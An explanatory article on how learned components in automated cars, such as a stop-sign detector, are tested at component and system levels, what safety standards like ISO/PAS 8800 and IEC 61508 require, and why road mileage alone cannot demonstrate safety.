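# Testing Machine-Learning Components for Safety: In Isolation or in the Whole System

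## What is a learned component, and at what levels can it be tested?

In machine learning, a training procedure sets a program's behaviour from example data, instead of a programmer writing out the rules. A learned component is a program built this way that forms part of a larger system, together with the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Cars use learned components to find road signs and pedestrians in camera images. If a component can contribute to an injury, its developers need evidence that it is safe enough, and much of that evidence comes from testing. They can test the component alone, the finished car, or something in between, and engineers disagree about how much each kind of test is worth.

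Safety assurance means arguing from evidence that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers often call the written argument a safety case. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence for every safety claim and reasoning that connects the two. For cars, the claim to support in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is "the absence of unreasonable risk", rather than zero risk. Because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast, ISO gave principles from which each project builds its own argument instead of setting detailed product requirements.

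The argument uses evidence from both verification and validation. Verification checks that a system or component meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that those requirements are right for the real use. If the requirements for a sign detector cover only daylight but the car will also drive at night, the detector can pass every verification test and the car will still fail validation.

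Machine-learning developers use "validation" differently, which causes much confusion. In ISTQB's *CTAI Syllabus v2.0*, a 2026 course text from an international body that certifies software testers, a "validation dataset" is the data developers use to compare and tune candidate models before testing the chosen one on separate data. This is a step in building the model and has little to do with whether it is fit for use. "Testing" also has two meanings. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the machine-learning community tests a model to estimate and improve its prediction accuracy, while the software-testing community tests a system for a wider range of qualities, such as robustness and efficiency.

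### The stop-sign detector

A traffic-sign detector for an automated car serves as a running example to help distinguish the parts. It comes from Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Richard Hawkins is a safety-case specialist at the University of York, and BSI, the British standards body, published the report in January 2025. The example illustrates how to apply the ISO document in one pass through the development cycle, and is not based on a fielded product.

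A stop sign passes through the car's software in this order:

1. A video camera delivers a frame.
2. Image pre-processing evens out the light, removes sensor noise and resizes the frame. It may also reject a frame that is too dark or too noisy, or that shows dead pixels, and a rejection can trigger a safe-state mechanism elsewhere in the car.
3. The detector draws a bounding box, four coordinates that mark the corners of a rectangle, around each object it finds.
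4. A classifier gives the contents of each box a label, such as "stop sign".
5. An object database combines the labelled boxes with data from other sources and tracks where each object is. Its capacity is finite, so it has to merge and discard entries.
6. A decision component chooses an action from the contents of the database.
7. Actuators carry the action out, here by braking.

The diagram shows steps 3 and 4 separately, but Hawkins uses YOLO ("you only look once"), a type of network that produces boxes and labels together, so a tester can't cleanly separate the two steps in the code. The smallest unit shown in a diagram may therefore be impossible to run on its own.

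Steps 2 to 4 make up the learned component. Hawkins calls these steps the AI system and leaves the object database outside it. A broader definition is more useful for discussing testing. Here, the AI system means one or more learned components plus the conventional software that combines or checks their outputs, so it includes the database. Real vehicles may have many learned components. The National Academies reproduce a typical architecture with eight computer-vision components in its perception subsystem alone. The encompassing system is the whole product, in this case the car with its sensors, decision component and brakes.

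All of this has to work within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system should operate. A driver-assistance system's ODD might be freeways in daytime and good weather. Hawkins uses the ODD to define what he calls the semantic input space, which is the roads, weather and signs that the car may encounter. The syntactic input space is the form of the data that the software receives, such as image size and resolution. A tester needs both, because a detector can be disrupted by a semantic change, such as fog on the road, or a syntactic one, such as a different camera.

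### Five levels

The integration level of a test is how much of the finished product the tester assembles to run it. Five levels are enough for the stop-sign example.

| Level | What the tester controls | What the tester can observe | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model file | The exact arrays of numbers that enter the network, usually from a stored, labelled dataset | Raw boxes and scores, and the network's internal values | An error rate on the dataset above a set limit |
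| 2. Learned component | Camera frames before any clean-up | Final boxes and labels, rejected frames, running time | A missed, invented or misplaced sign; an unusable frame that pre-processing lets through |
| 3. AI system | Sequences of frames, plus data from other sources such as GPS | Entries in the object database and how they change | A sign that is absent from the database, or present in the wrong place |
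| 4. Encompassing system in simulation | Road layout, weather, traffic, sign positions, the car's starting speed | The car's path and braking, along with its internal signals | The car runs the stop line, or brakes hard where there is no sign |
| 5. Encompassing system in the physical world | Route and time of day; on a test track, also the signs and other vehicles | The car's motion and whatever its recorders log | The same events as in simulation, with people and property at risk |

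Tests at the first two levels can give different results when the code around the model is wrong, though the levels look almost identical and many accounts merge them. If pre-processing swapped the red and blue channels of every frame, a test on the model file would give the same result as before, because its inputs never passed through that code. The deployed model may also differ from the trained one, because developers typically re-engineer a model for its target hardware, sometimes by compressing the network. ISTQB therefore has testers check the re-engineered model against its acceptance criteria again.

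Level 3 covers behavior over time. A car approaching a stop sign captures many frames of it, so missing the sign in one frame may do no harm if the database already holds it. The detector can also report the sign correctly but have it discarded because the database is full. A failure at level 2 therefore does not always cause one at level 3, and failures at level 3 can have other causes.

At level 4, the pass criterion is the vehicle's behaviour rather than the software's output. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes the usual test for lane-keeping software. A program generates a one-lane or two-lane road with a given length, curvature and number of turns. The software steers along it using camera images, and the test fails if the car leaves the road or crosses into the opposite lane. Developers run most system-level tests in simulation,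 partly to save money and partly because they can reproduce a crash safely. The runs are still slow and expensive, which *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists as an open problem. On a real road, testers also lose much of their control over the test, because they cannot exactly repeat conditions such as fog.

Other sources divide the levels differently. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) lists input tests on the datasets, then model tests on the model in isolation, then system tests. ISTQB also places levels for input data and the model before the conventional levels, and it reserves "component testing" for the parts that contain no AI. Elsewhere, the phrase may refer to testing the learned part, as it does here, where a component-level test feeds inputs to the learned component alone and judges its outputs directly. The vocabulary is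 not settled even within the car industry. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, a project still at an early stage in October 2026, is to define the terms for a new series of standards.

### Isolated, open-loop, simulated

Discussions of testing often conflate three distinctions. A test is isolated or integrated depending on how much of the product it includes. It is open-loop if the system's outputs have no effect on its later inputs, and closed-loop if they do. It is simulated or physical depending on where the inputs come from and what carries out the system's actions.

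An engineer might record the camera frames, GPS position and speed during a drive past a stop sign, then play the recording into the car's complete software and log the braking commands. This test is integrated because every software part from pre-processing to the decision component is running. It is also open-loop, because if the software orders hard braking, the next frame still shows the view from a car that did not brake. The test can show whether the command came in time, but not how the software behaves once the car starts to slow.

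The feedback loop matters more for some functions than for others. When a lane-keeping network that steers directly from images makes a small error, the car drifts slightly, and the next image is one that a correctly steered car would not have captured. The drift may then correct itself or grow. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of virtual and physical testing of self-driving cars, calls model-level testing ineffective for vehicles of this kind because the tester cannot trace how small prediction errors lead to a crash. It uses "model-level" to mean testing a standalone model on stationary data, which is both isolated and open-loop. Feedback is weaker for a stop-sign detector, because missing the sign in one frame changes the following frames only if it delays or prevents braking.

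Whether a test uses simulation is also separate from whether it isolates the component. Hawkins adds artificial haze to road images and runs the detector on them, which tests the component alone on partly synthetic inputs. Pointing a real camera at a real sign on a bench would be a physical test of the same isolated component. Tests that mix simulated and physical parts are also common. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* covers more than 90 papers on system-level testing, and over 30 of them address the gap between simulation and the road, some by putting real components into a simulated loop.

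### What changes when the unit is learned

For decades, software engineers have tested small units before large assemblies. This practice relies on features of hand-written code that learned components partly lack.

The first is a specification. A conventional component usually has a written description of what it should do, from which a tester can derive test cases. The National Academies argue that for a learned component a set of training examples replaces that description, and that the set is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible camera image. In the BSI example, the pool holds about 52,000 images from German roads. It contains no definition of a stop sign that a tester could check against the code. Hand-written software often has gaps in its specification too, so the difference is one of degree, though it is large.

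Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a single-author preprint, offers a formal substitute. The behaviour *B(c)* depends on the whole configuration *c*, which includes the code, the data, the trained weights and the machine that runs them. The specification then consists of an evaluation dataset *D*, some measures *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, and a threshold *τ* for each. A configuration is acceptable if

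*m*ⱼ(*B(c)*, *D*) ≤ *τ*ⱼ for every *j*,

with the inequality reversed where a higher score is better. For the detector, *D* would be labelled road images, one measure would be the share of stop signs missed, and its threshold the largest tolerable share. If *D* contains no fog, a pass carries no information about fog.

Testers work from finite samples, so whether a component passes also depends on chance. Alenezi calls a test procedure sound at level *δ* if it accepts an unacceptable configuration with probability at most *δ*. Suppose a detector misses one sign in ten, and that rate is unacceptable. It would pass a test on a single image 90% of the time, but it would get through thirty independent images without a miss only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), which would satisfy a *δ* of 5%. This calculation depends on the images being independent. Thirty consecutive frames of one sign resemble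 one another, so they provide far less evidence than images of thirty different signs.

The second missing feature is a known correct answer. Testers call the source of expected results an oracle, and ISTQB treats its absence as a standing problem for AI systems. A person can usually tell whether a photograph contains a stop sign, but someone still has to look at the image and draw the box correctly. If a branch hides half the sign, the team must also decide whether the box should enclose the visible half or the whole sign. Hawkins's rule is to enclose the whole sign, and a team that chose otherwise would score the same detector differently. The vast majority of images the car could encounter have no label. Metamorphic testing is a partial remedy, because it checks a relation between outputs when the correct output is unknown. For example, if an image is made slightly darker, the detector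 should still find the same sign in the same place.

Testers also have to infer from the inputs they tested how a component will behave on similar ones. If a programmer has written a rule that triggers above 50 km/h, testers can learn a lot from tests at 49, 50 and 51, because anyone reading the code can see that 70 takes the same path as 51. A neural network has no such readable branches. Extending a result from tested images to the ones between them requires assuming that similar inputs produce suitably similar outputs, and the National Academies note that some learning algorithms have difficulty meeting this smoothness assumption. They cite a classifier for bears and dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background, a flaw that a test set of bears in snow would not have revealed. Stickers on real objects have also caused errors in vision systems, and a detector trained on stop signs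 in ordinary conditions would be less reliable on the same signs in harsh ones.

ISTQB distinguishes locked systems, whose behaviour stays fixed after deployment, from adaptive systems, which continue to learn. It gives traffic-sign recognition as a typical use of locked systems, so the stop-sign case avoids the complication of a detector that changes during use. Test results for a locked detector continue to apply until the developers retrain it, which produces a new system to test.

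### The rule

Mike Cohn's test pyramid is the standard picture of where effort should go in conventional software testing, with many tests of small units at the bottom and few of the whole system at the top. *Reframing the Test Pyramid for Digitally Transformed Organizations* (2020) argues that the pyramid doesn't work for machine learning, because testers can no longer write deterministic test cases and often cannot see how to divide the system into units, so they have to judge quality at the level of the whole system.

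The first half of that argument is right about single cases, but it does not support the conclusion, because a tester can set a statistical threshold for a component as easily as for a car. The strength of the second half depends on the design. It is strong for a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, but much weaker for the stop-sign detector, which has a clear input, a clear output and its own requirements.

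Many safety engineers instead follow the pyramid and test the learned component at the lowest practical level, but they then have to show that the tests have covered enough of the safety requirements, the operating conditions and the failures particular to learned models.

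## What do safety standards ask for at each level?

Safety standards divided software testing into levels long before cars used machine learning. Newer documents for AI keep those levels and add the trained model as another item to test. They differ on whether a developer must test the model in isolation, and on where the model ends and the rest of the software begins.

### Separate evidence for each level

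IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and its third part covers software. ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. Under part 6, which covers software, developers verify each unit, then the units together as they integrate them, and finally the complete embedded software in an environment similar to the target hardware.

IEC 61508-3 has a similar order. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reproduces the standard's lists of techniques. The lists include tables for module testing and integration, for combining the software with its hardware, and for validating the software as part of the whole safety system. Many techniques recur, and black-box testing, in which the tester judges outputs without looking at the code,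 is in all three tables. The tables differ mainly in which document the tests have to trace back to. Module and integration tests trace back to the software design, tests of the software on its hardware to the design requirements for combining the two, and validation tests to the specification of safety requirements.

A pass at one level therefore can't replace a pass at another. Suppose the object database in the stop-sign car merges two entries if they are less than half a metre apart. A module test can check the merging routine at 49 and 51 centimetres, which nobody could arrange reliably from a moving car. But the half-metre threshold used in the module test comes from the design. If some junctions have two different signs closer together than that, the routine will pass its module tests and still delete a stop sign. Only a test against the safety requirements would show the mistake.

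Testing at the lowest level also provides evidence that higher levels rarely can, such as structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. IEC 61508-3 includes 100% coverage of statements and of branches among its techniques. Much of a car's software handles faults that may never occur on a test drive, so road testing alone would leave that code untested.

These standards still govern the conventional parts of a car that uses AI. ISO/PAS 8800, the source of the stop-sign example, requires developers to meet ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and ordinary design faults. For example, the code that resizes camera frames needs the usual unit tests, whatever the team decides about the detector.

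### Isolated and integrated tests

Clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers verification and validation. Its central requirement, as Hawkins restates it, is that developers test both the AI components that "can be tested stand-alone" and the integrated AI system. A carmaker must therefore test the detector on its own, however many miles the car has driven, and then test the AI system that contains it.

The requirement doesn't rank the two kinds of test, so it differs slightly from the engineers' rule of testing at the lowest practical level. "Practical" allows for cost, while "can be tested" seems to refer only to whether a test is possible. Read literally, the requirement means a team must run isolated tests that are feasible but expensive, though it has some freedom over how many. ISO's subclauses put component testing before integration and safety validation, which fits a bottom-up sequence but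 doesn't state a preference for one level.

The other requirements that Hawkins restates fill in the sequence:

1. For each AI component, every test case needs pass/fail criteria. Together, the cases have to verify the component's safety requirements adequately within the specified input space. Developers derive them with established methods, including some from ISO 26262-6.
2. For integration, developers plan the steps by which they join components into larger ones until the AI system is complete. They check that each assembly matches the architecture and meets the AI safety requirements.
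3. For validation, they confirm that the AI system still meets its allocated safety requirements once it is in the encompassing system.

For a learned component, the team needs a pass/fail threshold for the whole set of test frames as well as a criterion for each frame. A missed detection in a single foggy frame fails its test case but may do no harm on the road. Most of the safety argument will depend on the threshold for the whole set.

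"Validation" has a narrower meaning in step 3 than in general engineering. It means checking that the detector meets its requirements in the car, so a detector could pass even if those requirements were wrong. ISO leaves hazard analysis out of the document and treats it as part of the safety engineering of the whole vehicle, so most of the evidence that the requirements are right has to come from there.

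A component-level failure does not always require retraining. If the component meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the developers have to identify that part and report it to the team developing the encompassing system. A carmaker that learns the detector is unreliable in heavy rain could exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain, or add a second source of information about stop signs. A vehicle test in which the car missed a stop line would give much less guidance, because the cause could lie anywhere between the camera and the brakes.

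Hawkins's example ends with verifying the component. It doesn't illustrate the integration steps or validation in the vehicle, the parts for which developers have the least precedent.

TR 5469 divides the work in a similar way, but as advice. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, system-level testing is "a complement" to verification and validation at the detailed level. Tests in the real world can expose hazards that the hazard analysis missed. Physical tests also capture effects that are difficult to simulate, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop. For the model itself, the advice is about the test data. A team testing the stop-sign detector would have to answer four questions:

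- Does the dataset contain examples of every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, such as approaching a stop sign in fog?
- For each risk, do the examples include all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it, such as thin and dense fog?
- Are there enough examples of each situation, and are they diverse enough?
- Do the results stay stable under variations that a person would consider part of the same situation?

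Some of these questions, including the one about variations, also apply to system-level tests. A test drive in only one kind of fog leaves other kinds untested, just as a dataset with only one kind does.

### The trained model as a test level

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), also known as TS 42119-2, applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. It keeps unit, integration, system and acceptance testing and adds two levels that typically come between unit and integration testing. Data quality testing examines the data used for the model, and model testing checks that the model itself performs acceptably for its intended use. Unit testing then covers code structures below the level of the model. Each model in a system gets its own data and model tests, and testers repeat the initial model tests periodically after deployment.

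This is a weaker requirement to test in isolation than the one in ISO/PAS 8800, because the choice of test levels depends on risk. A team selects model testing if it regards the model's performance as a risk, and a test item doesn't always have to go through every level. The difference matters little for a stop-sign detector, whose performance is plainly a risk. It could matter more for a component whose errors seem harmless, because a flawed risk analysis could lead the team to skip a level it needed.

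The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, published assurance objectives for autonomous systems at three broader levels: the computation, the autonomy architecture and the platform (SCSC, 2022). The computation maps an input to an output, as the detector does, and work at this level mostly aims to prevent faults. The architecture integrates computations into a system and is mostly meant to tolerate their faults, for example with health checks on sensors. The platform is the whole car, and its objectives concern what the car should and shouldn't do. The levels are parts of a safety argument more than stages of testing, because the developer has to show that each objective is met, and test results are one way to do so.

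The documents also draw the boundary around the model in different places. In the earlier example of swapped colour channels, tests of the integrated AI system should find the fault if Hawkins's boundary is used. Under TS 42119-2, the pre-processing code would get unit tests and its connection to the model would get integration tests. SCSC puts the pre-processing of training data at the computation level and the pre-processing of live sensor data at the architecture level. All three schemes have a place for the check, but if a supplier delivers a model under one scheme and a carmaker integrates it under another, each could assume that the other has done it.

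AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, avoids some of this ambiguity by following one learned component through its development. Developers start with the safety requirements the system places on the component, then work through data, training and verification before deploying the model in the system. SCSC maps its objectives onto those of AMLAS, which indicates that the two are broadly compatible. AMLAS is a process for building a safety argument, so it complements a list of test levels.

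### What carries over from conventional testing

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the tables in IEC 61508-3 row by row, and the entry in most rows is that the technique also applies to AI elements. This seems at first to allow developers to apply the standard's techniques to a neural network and count the result as evidence.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into classes by how far existing safety standards can cover it, and Annex A applies only to Class I, where they can. Clause 9, on verification and validation, deals with Class II, particularly models that developers derive from data. A stop-sign detector trained on thousands of images belongs in Class II, so the entries in Annex A don't prove that the conventional techniques are sufficient for it.

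Within the annex, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition separates software that is the same for every application, such as the libraries that run the calculations, from the model, which depends on the application. Coding standards apply to the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to models. Formal verification, which means mathematically proving properties of the software, is possible to some degree but hardly for a whole AI system. Limits on module size refer to numbers of parameters, nodes or layers instead of lines of code.

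Structural coverage shows the problem most clearly. Deep neural networks typically contain no branching statements, so one photograph of a road can run nearly every line of the model's code. That gives close to 100% statement coverage without testing how the model handles fog. Clause 9 explains that the measure works better on conventional software because the structure of the code partly matches the structure of the problem, and testers can design tests from either. If the problem has a special case for temporary signs, the code probably has a branch for it. Most learned models lack that correspondence, which makes many existing techniques inefficient or even ineffective.

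The clause's other difficulty is that developers can't separate the measures they take against different risks. In conventional safety software, they match each identified risk with one or more measures, and they usually design the measures not to interfere with one another, so they can verify each on its own. With a learned model, a measure may be a batch of extra training images. A team might add foggy scenes to reduce misses in fog, and later add images of signs half hidden by branches. The second batch changes the same weights as the first and could undo part of the improvement in fog. The team would therefore have to repeat its fog tests after every retraining, whatever its purpose. Testing the model separately from the car doesn't avoid this problem, because the interference happens inside the model.

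TR 5469 describes two options. Developers can analyse the trained model until people understand its behaviour, which would in theory let them treat it as Class I, but this is generally harder. Or they can add indirect evidence from the development process, such as how they chose the data and how they kept training and test data independent. This indirect evidence is weaker than a direct test of behaviour, because a careful process can still produce a model that misses signs. But it can make the test results more believable, for example by ruling out that the detector was trained on the test images.

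The table compares the documents on isolated testing. ISO 26262-6 resembles IEC 61508-3 closely enough to share its row.

| Document | Levels | Is isolated testing required? | If isolation is difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 | Modules and their integration; software on its hardware; system validation | Module testing is a separate activity, designed for conventional code | Modular design with defined interfaces, which should prevent the difficulty |
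| ISO/PAS 8800, as restated by Hawkins | AI component; integrated AI system; encompassing system | Required for components that can be tested stand-alone | Tests of the integrated AI system; ISO also has an annex on identifying software units within neural networks |
| TR 5469, Bureau of Indian Standards edition | Model; system, in virtual and physical tests | Advised, with system tests as a complement | Architectural measures, such as a supervising function that keeps behaviour within safe limits |
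| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Unit; data quality; model; integration; system; acceptance | Depends on the assessed risk | A choice of other levels, or a way of treating the risk without testing |
| SCSC objectives | Computation; autonomy architecture; platform | No fixed test order; evidence for objectives at each level | Objectives for tolerating faults at the architecture level |

### Requirements and guidance

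In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*). Anyone who claims conformity must meet every requirement, but claiming it is usually voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. ISO 26262 is voluntary, although companies throughout the automotive supply chain often expect each other to follow it.

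ISO/PAS 8800 contains 49 requirements by the same authors' count, including the rule on stand-alone and integrated testing. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can produce faster than a full standard and may later convert into one. No law required conformity with it when those authors were writing.

TS 42119-2 also contains requirements, though few of them concern levels. Testers must follow the processes of the existing software-testing series and document their work in its format. They must also determine a suitable treatment for each risk that testing can address. The passages that describe model testing mostly use words like "typically", so a company could conform without testing every model in isolation if its risk analysis supported that decision.

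TR 5469 and the SCSC objectives are guidance. SCSC presents its example techniques as possibilities and lets developers argue that an objective needs only superficial treatment in a particular application. In 2022, the group said that its objectives were based much more on theory than on practice and were not yet proven through use. The newer edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), has the same aim.

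A successor to TR 5469, the TS 22440 series, is in preparation. According to BSI, a joint working group is writing it, made up of AI specialists from one international committee and functional-safety specialists from another. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, when it was still well short of publication. The new series will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements, unlike a technical report. Until it appears, TR 5469 remains the general reference for safety functions both within and outside the car industry.

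### How far carmakers apply ISO/PAS 8800

Companies don't necessarily follow the requirements in a standard. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, written in partnership with IBM, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve people about how the industry applies ISO/PAS 8800. They found that some individuals were familiar with the standard but none applied it formally, and that organisations largely lacked a framework for conforming to it.

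This is partly because there is no legal obligation and partly because the document is new. One participant expected outside experts to find mistakes in the first version and later versions to correct them. Companies therefore have a reason to wait, since they might have to reorganise their testing again if they did it around the current wording.

Twelve interviews are too few to establish what share of firms apply the document. Eight of the participants worked in Sweden, three in Germany and one in Japan, and only four worked in system or functional safety. The others included researchers, business developers and an IT architect, some of whom may not have known what their company's safety department was doing. The study also relied on participants' accounts and included no observation of development work. Still, the participants had a median of 25 years in industry, and at least some of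 them would probably have mentioned formal use if it were widespread.

Some participants doubted that even established standards describe what companies do. One claimed that firms declare conformity with ISO 26262 while skipping work it requires. Others objected that ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 assume development in a fixed sequence, from requirements through design to testing, while software teams now release changes continuously. This mismatch is a problem for learned components because teams must re-examine the evidence for the model and for every level above it after each retraining.

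In a second round, six other practitioners assessed where AI tools could do some of the conformity work. The resulting scheme rates the potential for automation as high for verification under clause 12 and medium for validation, with people involved in both. These ratings are the opinion of a small group, but they are plausible for the stop-sign car. A computer can rerun a labelled image set overnight, whereas judging whether the car behaves safely at a real junction takes equipment, a driver and someone to interpret the result.

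The first group placed much of the testing work at the boundary between software and hardware, because manufacturers sell many variants of each vehicle. If a carmaker offers three cameras and two onboard computers, engineers have to integrate and check the same stop-sign detector with six combinations. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld recommend offering fewer, better-defined variants so that engineers can verify each more thoroughly.

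## Why test at the lowest level that is practical?

Engineers have four reasons to put much of their testing effort into the learned component alone. They can choose its inputs exactly, see its outputs directly, trace a failure to its cause more easily, and run many more tests on the same budget.

### Control over inputs

A tester needs only an image to check how the stop-sign detector handles a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. On a public road, the tester would have to find a junction with an overgrown sign and wait for a foggy evening. Hawkins includes combinations of conditions like this in his verification data, some of them made by altering existing photographs.

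A simulator can create the scene on demand, but the tester then has less control over what reaches the detector and when. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving golf cart that used a YOLO detector. The simulator took about a minute to process 57 seconds of driving, and the lag built up during a run. The timing also changed from run to run, so the team couldn't repeat a test exactly. If they had retrained the detector and seen the cart behave differently, they couldn't have been sure that the new model was the cause. Stored images avoid this problem because the detector receives the same pixels every time.

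### Masking

Direct observation matters because a component can make a mistake that never shows in the behaviour of the system around it. This is called masking, and software testers worked out its mechanism long before cars used neural networks. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, presented a way to estimate how likely a program is to reveal its faults. The letters stand for propagation, infection and execution, which happen in the reverse order. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, explain that a fault causes a failure only if all three occur:

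1. Execution: an input makes the faulty code run.
2. Infection: the faulty code puts a wrong value into the program's data.
3. Propagation: the wrong value survives until it affects an output.

Suppose the code that merges nearby signs in the object database uses the wrong distance threshold. The code runs whenever the car detects two signs, but it corrupts the data only if their distance apart falls between the correct threshold and the wrong one. The database then loses a sign. If the lost sign is a stop sign, but the car stops anyway because the vehicle ahead has stopped, the error doesn't propagate and the test passes. Voas and Miller call an error like this "cancelled".

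The model needs a small change for a learned component. Execution is easy to achieve because almost any image runs nearly all of a neural network's code, but the tester still has to find the kind of image that the network gets wrong. Infection is a missing or incorrect box, and propagation occurs when that error passes through the object database and the decision component to the brakes. A component-level test needs only the first two events, while a system-level test that judges the car's motion also needs propagation. *Dynamic Impact Analysis*, a dissertation on how errors spread through programs, describes satisfying the propagation condition as "both important and expensive".

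Testers can measure masking by estimating how often errors propagate. Voas and Miller pause a program, replace one stored value with a random one, and let the program continue. If the output changes in 3 runs out of 10, the estimated probability of propagation is 0.3. An equivalent test for the car would delete the detector's boxes for a sign during simulated approaches and check whether the car still stops. If it overruns the line in 2 approaches out of 100, about 1 in 50 such errors propagates.

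Systems mask errors partly because they reduce a lot of data to a few actions. Voas and Miller report that faults are more likely to stay hidden when software has far more possible inputs than possible outputs. For example, a function that returns only whether a number is odd or even still gives the right answer for about half of the wrong numbers it could receive. The car turns millions of pixels into a decision to brake or not, so many different errors lead to the same action.

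Their remedy is for modules to expose more of their internal data, although programmers usually try to hide it. Testers can do the same with a car by recording the detector's boxes during a system-level test and comparing them with the true positions of the signs, which reveals errors that the car's motion would have hidden. A simulator already holds the true positions, while on a real road someone has to label the recording. In simulation, logging therefore makes errors almost as easy to observe as in component tests, but the tester still has to run the whole car.

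### The number of tests

Suppose the detector errs on 1 input in 1,000, and 1 error in 50 changes the car's behaviour. Each component test uses an image of a different sign, and each system test is an approach to a different sign. If *p* is the probability that a single test fails, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to fall to 5%, which gives

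*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For the component, *p* is 0.001 and *n* is about 2,995. For the system, *p* is 0.001/50, or 0.00002, and *n* is about 149,800. Masking alone multiplies the number of tests by 50.

System tests also take longer to run. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) rates the execution time as low when a network processes stored images and high when it drives a simulated car. If, for illustration, an image takes a tenth of a second and a simulated approach takes a minute, the 2,995 images would take about five minutes on one computer and the 149,800 approaches would take 104 days. A company with a thousand computers could finish the approaches in two and a half hours, but it would still pay for all the computing. Component tests, however, require someone to label the images.

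The formula requires independent tests, and consecutive video frames are not independent. At 30 frames a second, 2,995 frames cover only about 100 seconds of driving, in which the car may drive by just two or three signs in the same weather. If the team filmed at noon, every frame can pass even if the detector fails when the sun is low.

### Finding the cause

When a component test fails, engineers know which image triggered the failure and have only a few possible causes to check: the model, the code around it, or a wrong label. But when a car overruns a stop line, they have to search the whole chain from camera to brakes.

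They will also have fewer failures to work from. Voas and Miller note that debugging is easiest when a fault causes frequent failures, because each one provides new information. In the example above, 149,800 system tests would produce about three failures on average. The same number of component tests would produce about 150, which might be enough to show that most of the missed signs were in low sun.

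*Propagation and infection analysis (PIA) applied to debugging* (Voas and Morell, 1990) used estimates of infection and propagation to reduce the number of places in a program to check by hand. Neural networks have no obvious equivalent, because engineers usually can't trace an error to one faulty weight. They depend more on patterns among the images on which the network fails, so they need many failures.

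### Proving safety by driving

The same formula shows why road testing alone can't establish a very low failure rate before a car goes on sale. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as an independent test. The American traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

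A fleet needs many more miles to measure its rate precisely or to show an improvement, but far fewer if the outcome is more common than death. Kalra and Paddock calculated these distances, all for 95% confidence:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
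| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Later criticism has corrected details of the calculation but not changed its conclusion. The blog Driverless Future objected that it should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. By the blog's figures, this would raise the required mileage by about 9%. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The 275 million miles don't depend on a bell curve, and the two larger figures for deaths assume nearly 100 deaths, which is enough to make the approximation reasonable.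 The criticism matters more for real fleets, which have had far fewer deaths.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is close to 275 million miles, the smallest figure for deaths. Waymo added 50 million of its miles in the three months to the end of June. At that pace, 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half, but 11 billion would take 55 years.

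Waymo's mileage still isn't the demonstration that Kalra and Paddock described, because it includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after hitting the back of a Waymo car, falling, and being struck by another car. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give a newer American rate, 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. At that rate, a fleet would need about 250 million miles with no deaths for this demonstration, or about 395 million with one. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo's record goes back to 2019 and almost certainly covers many versions of the software.

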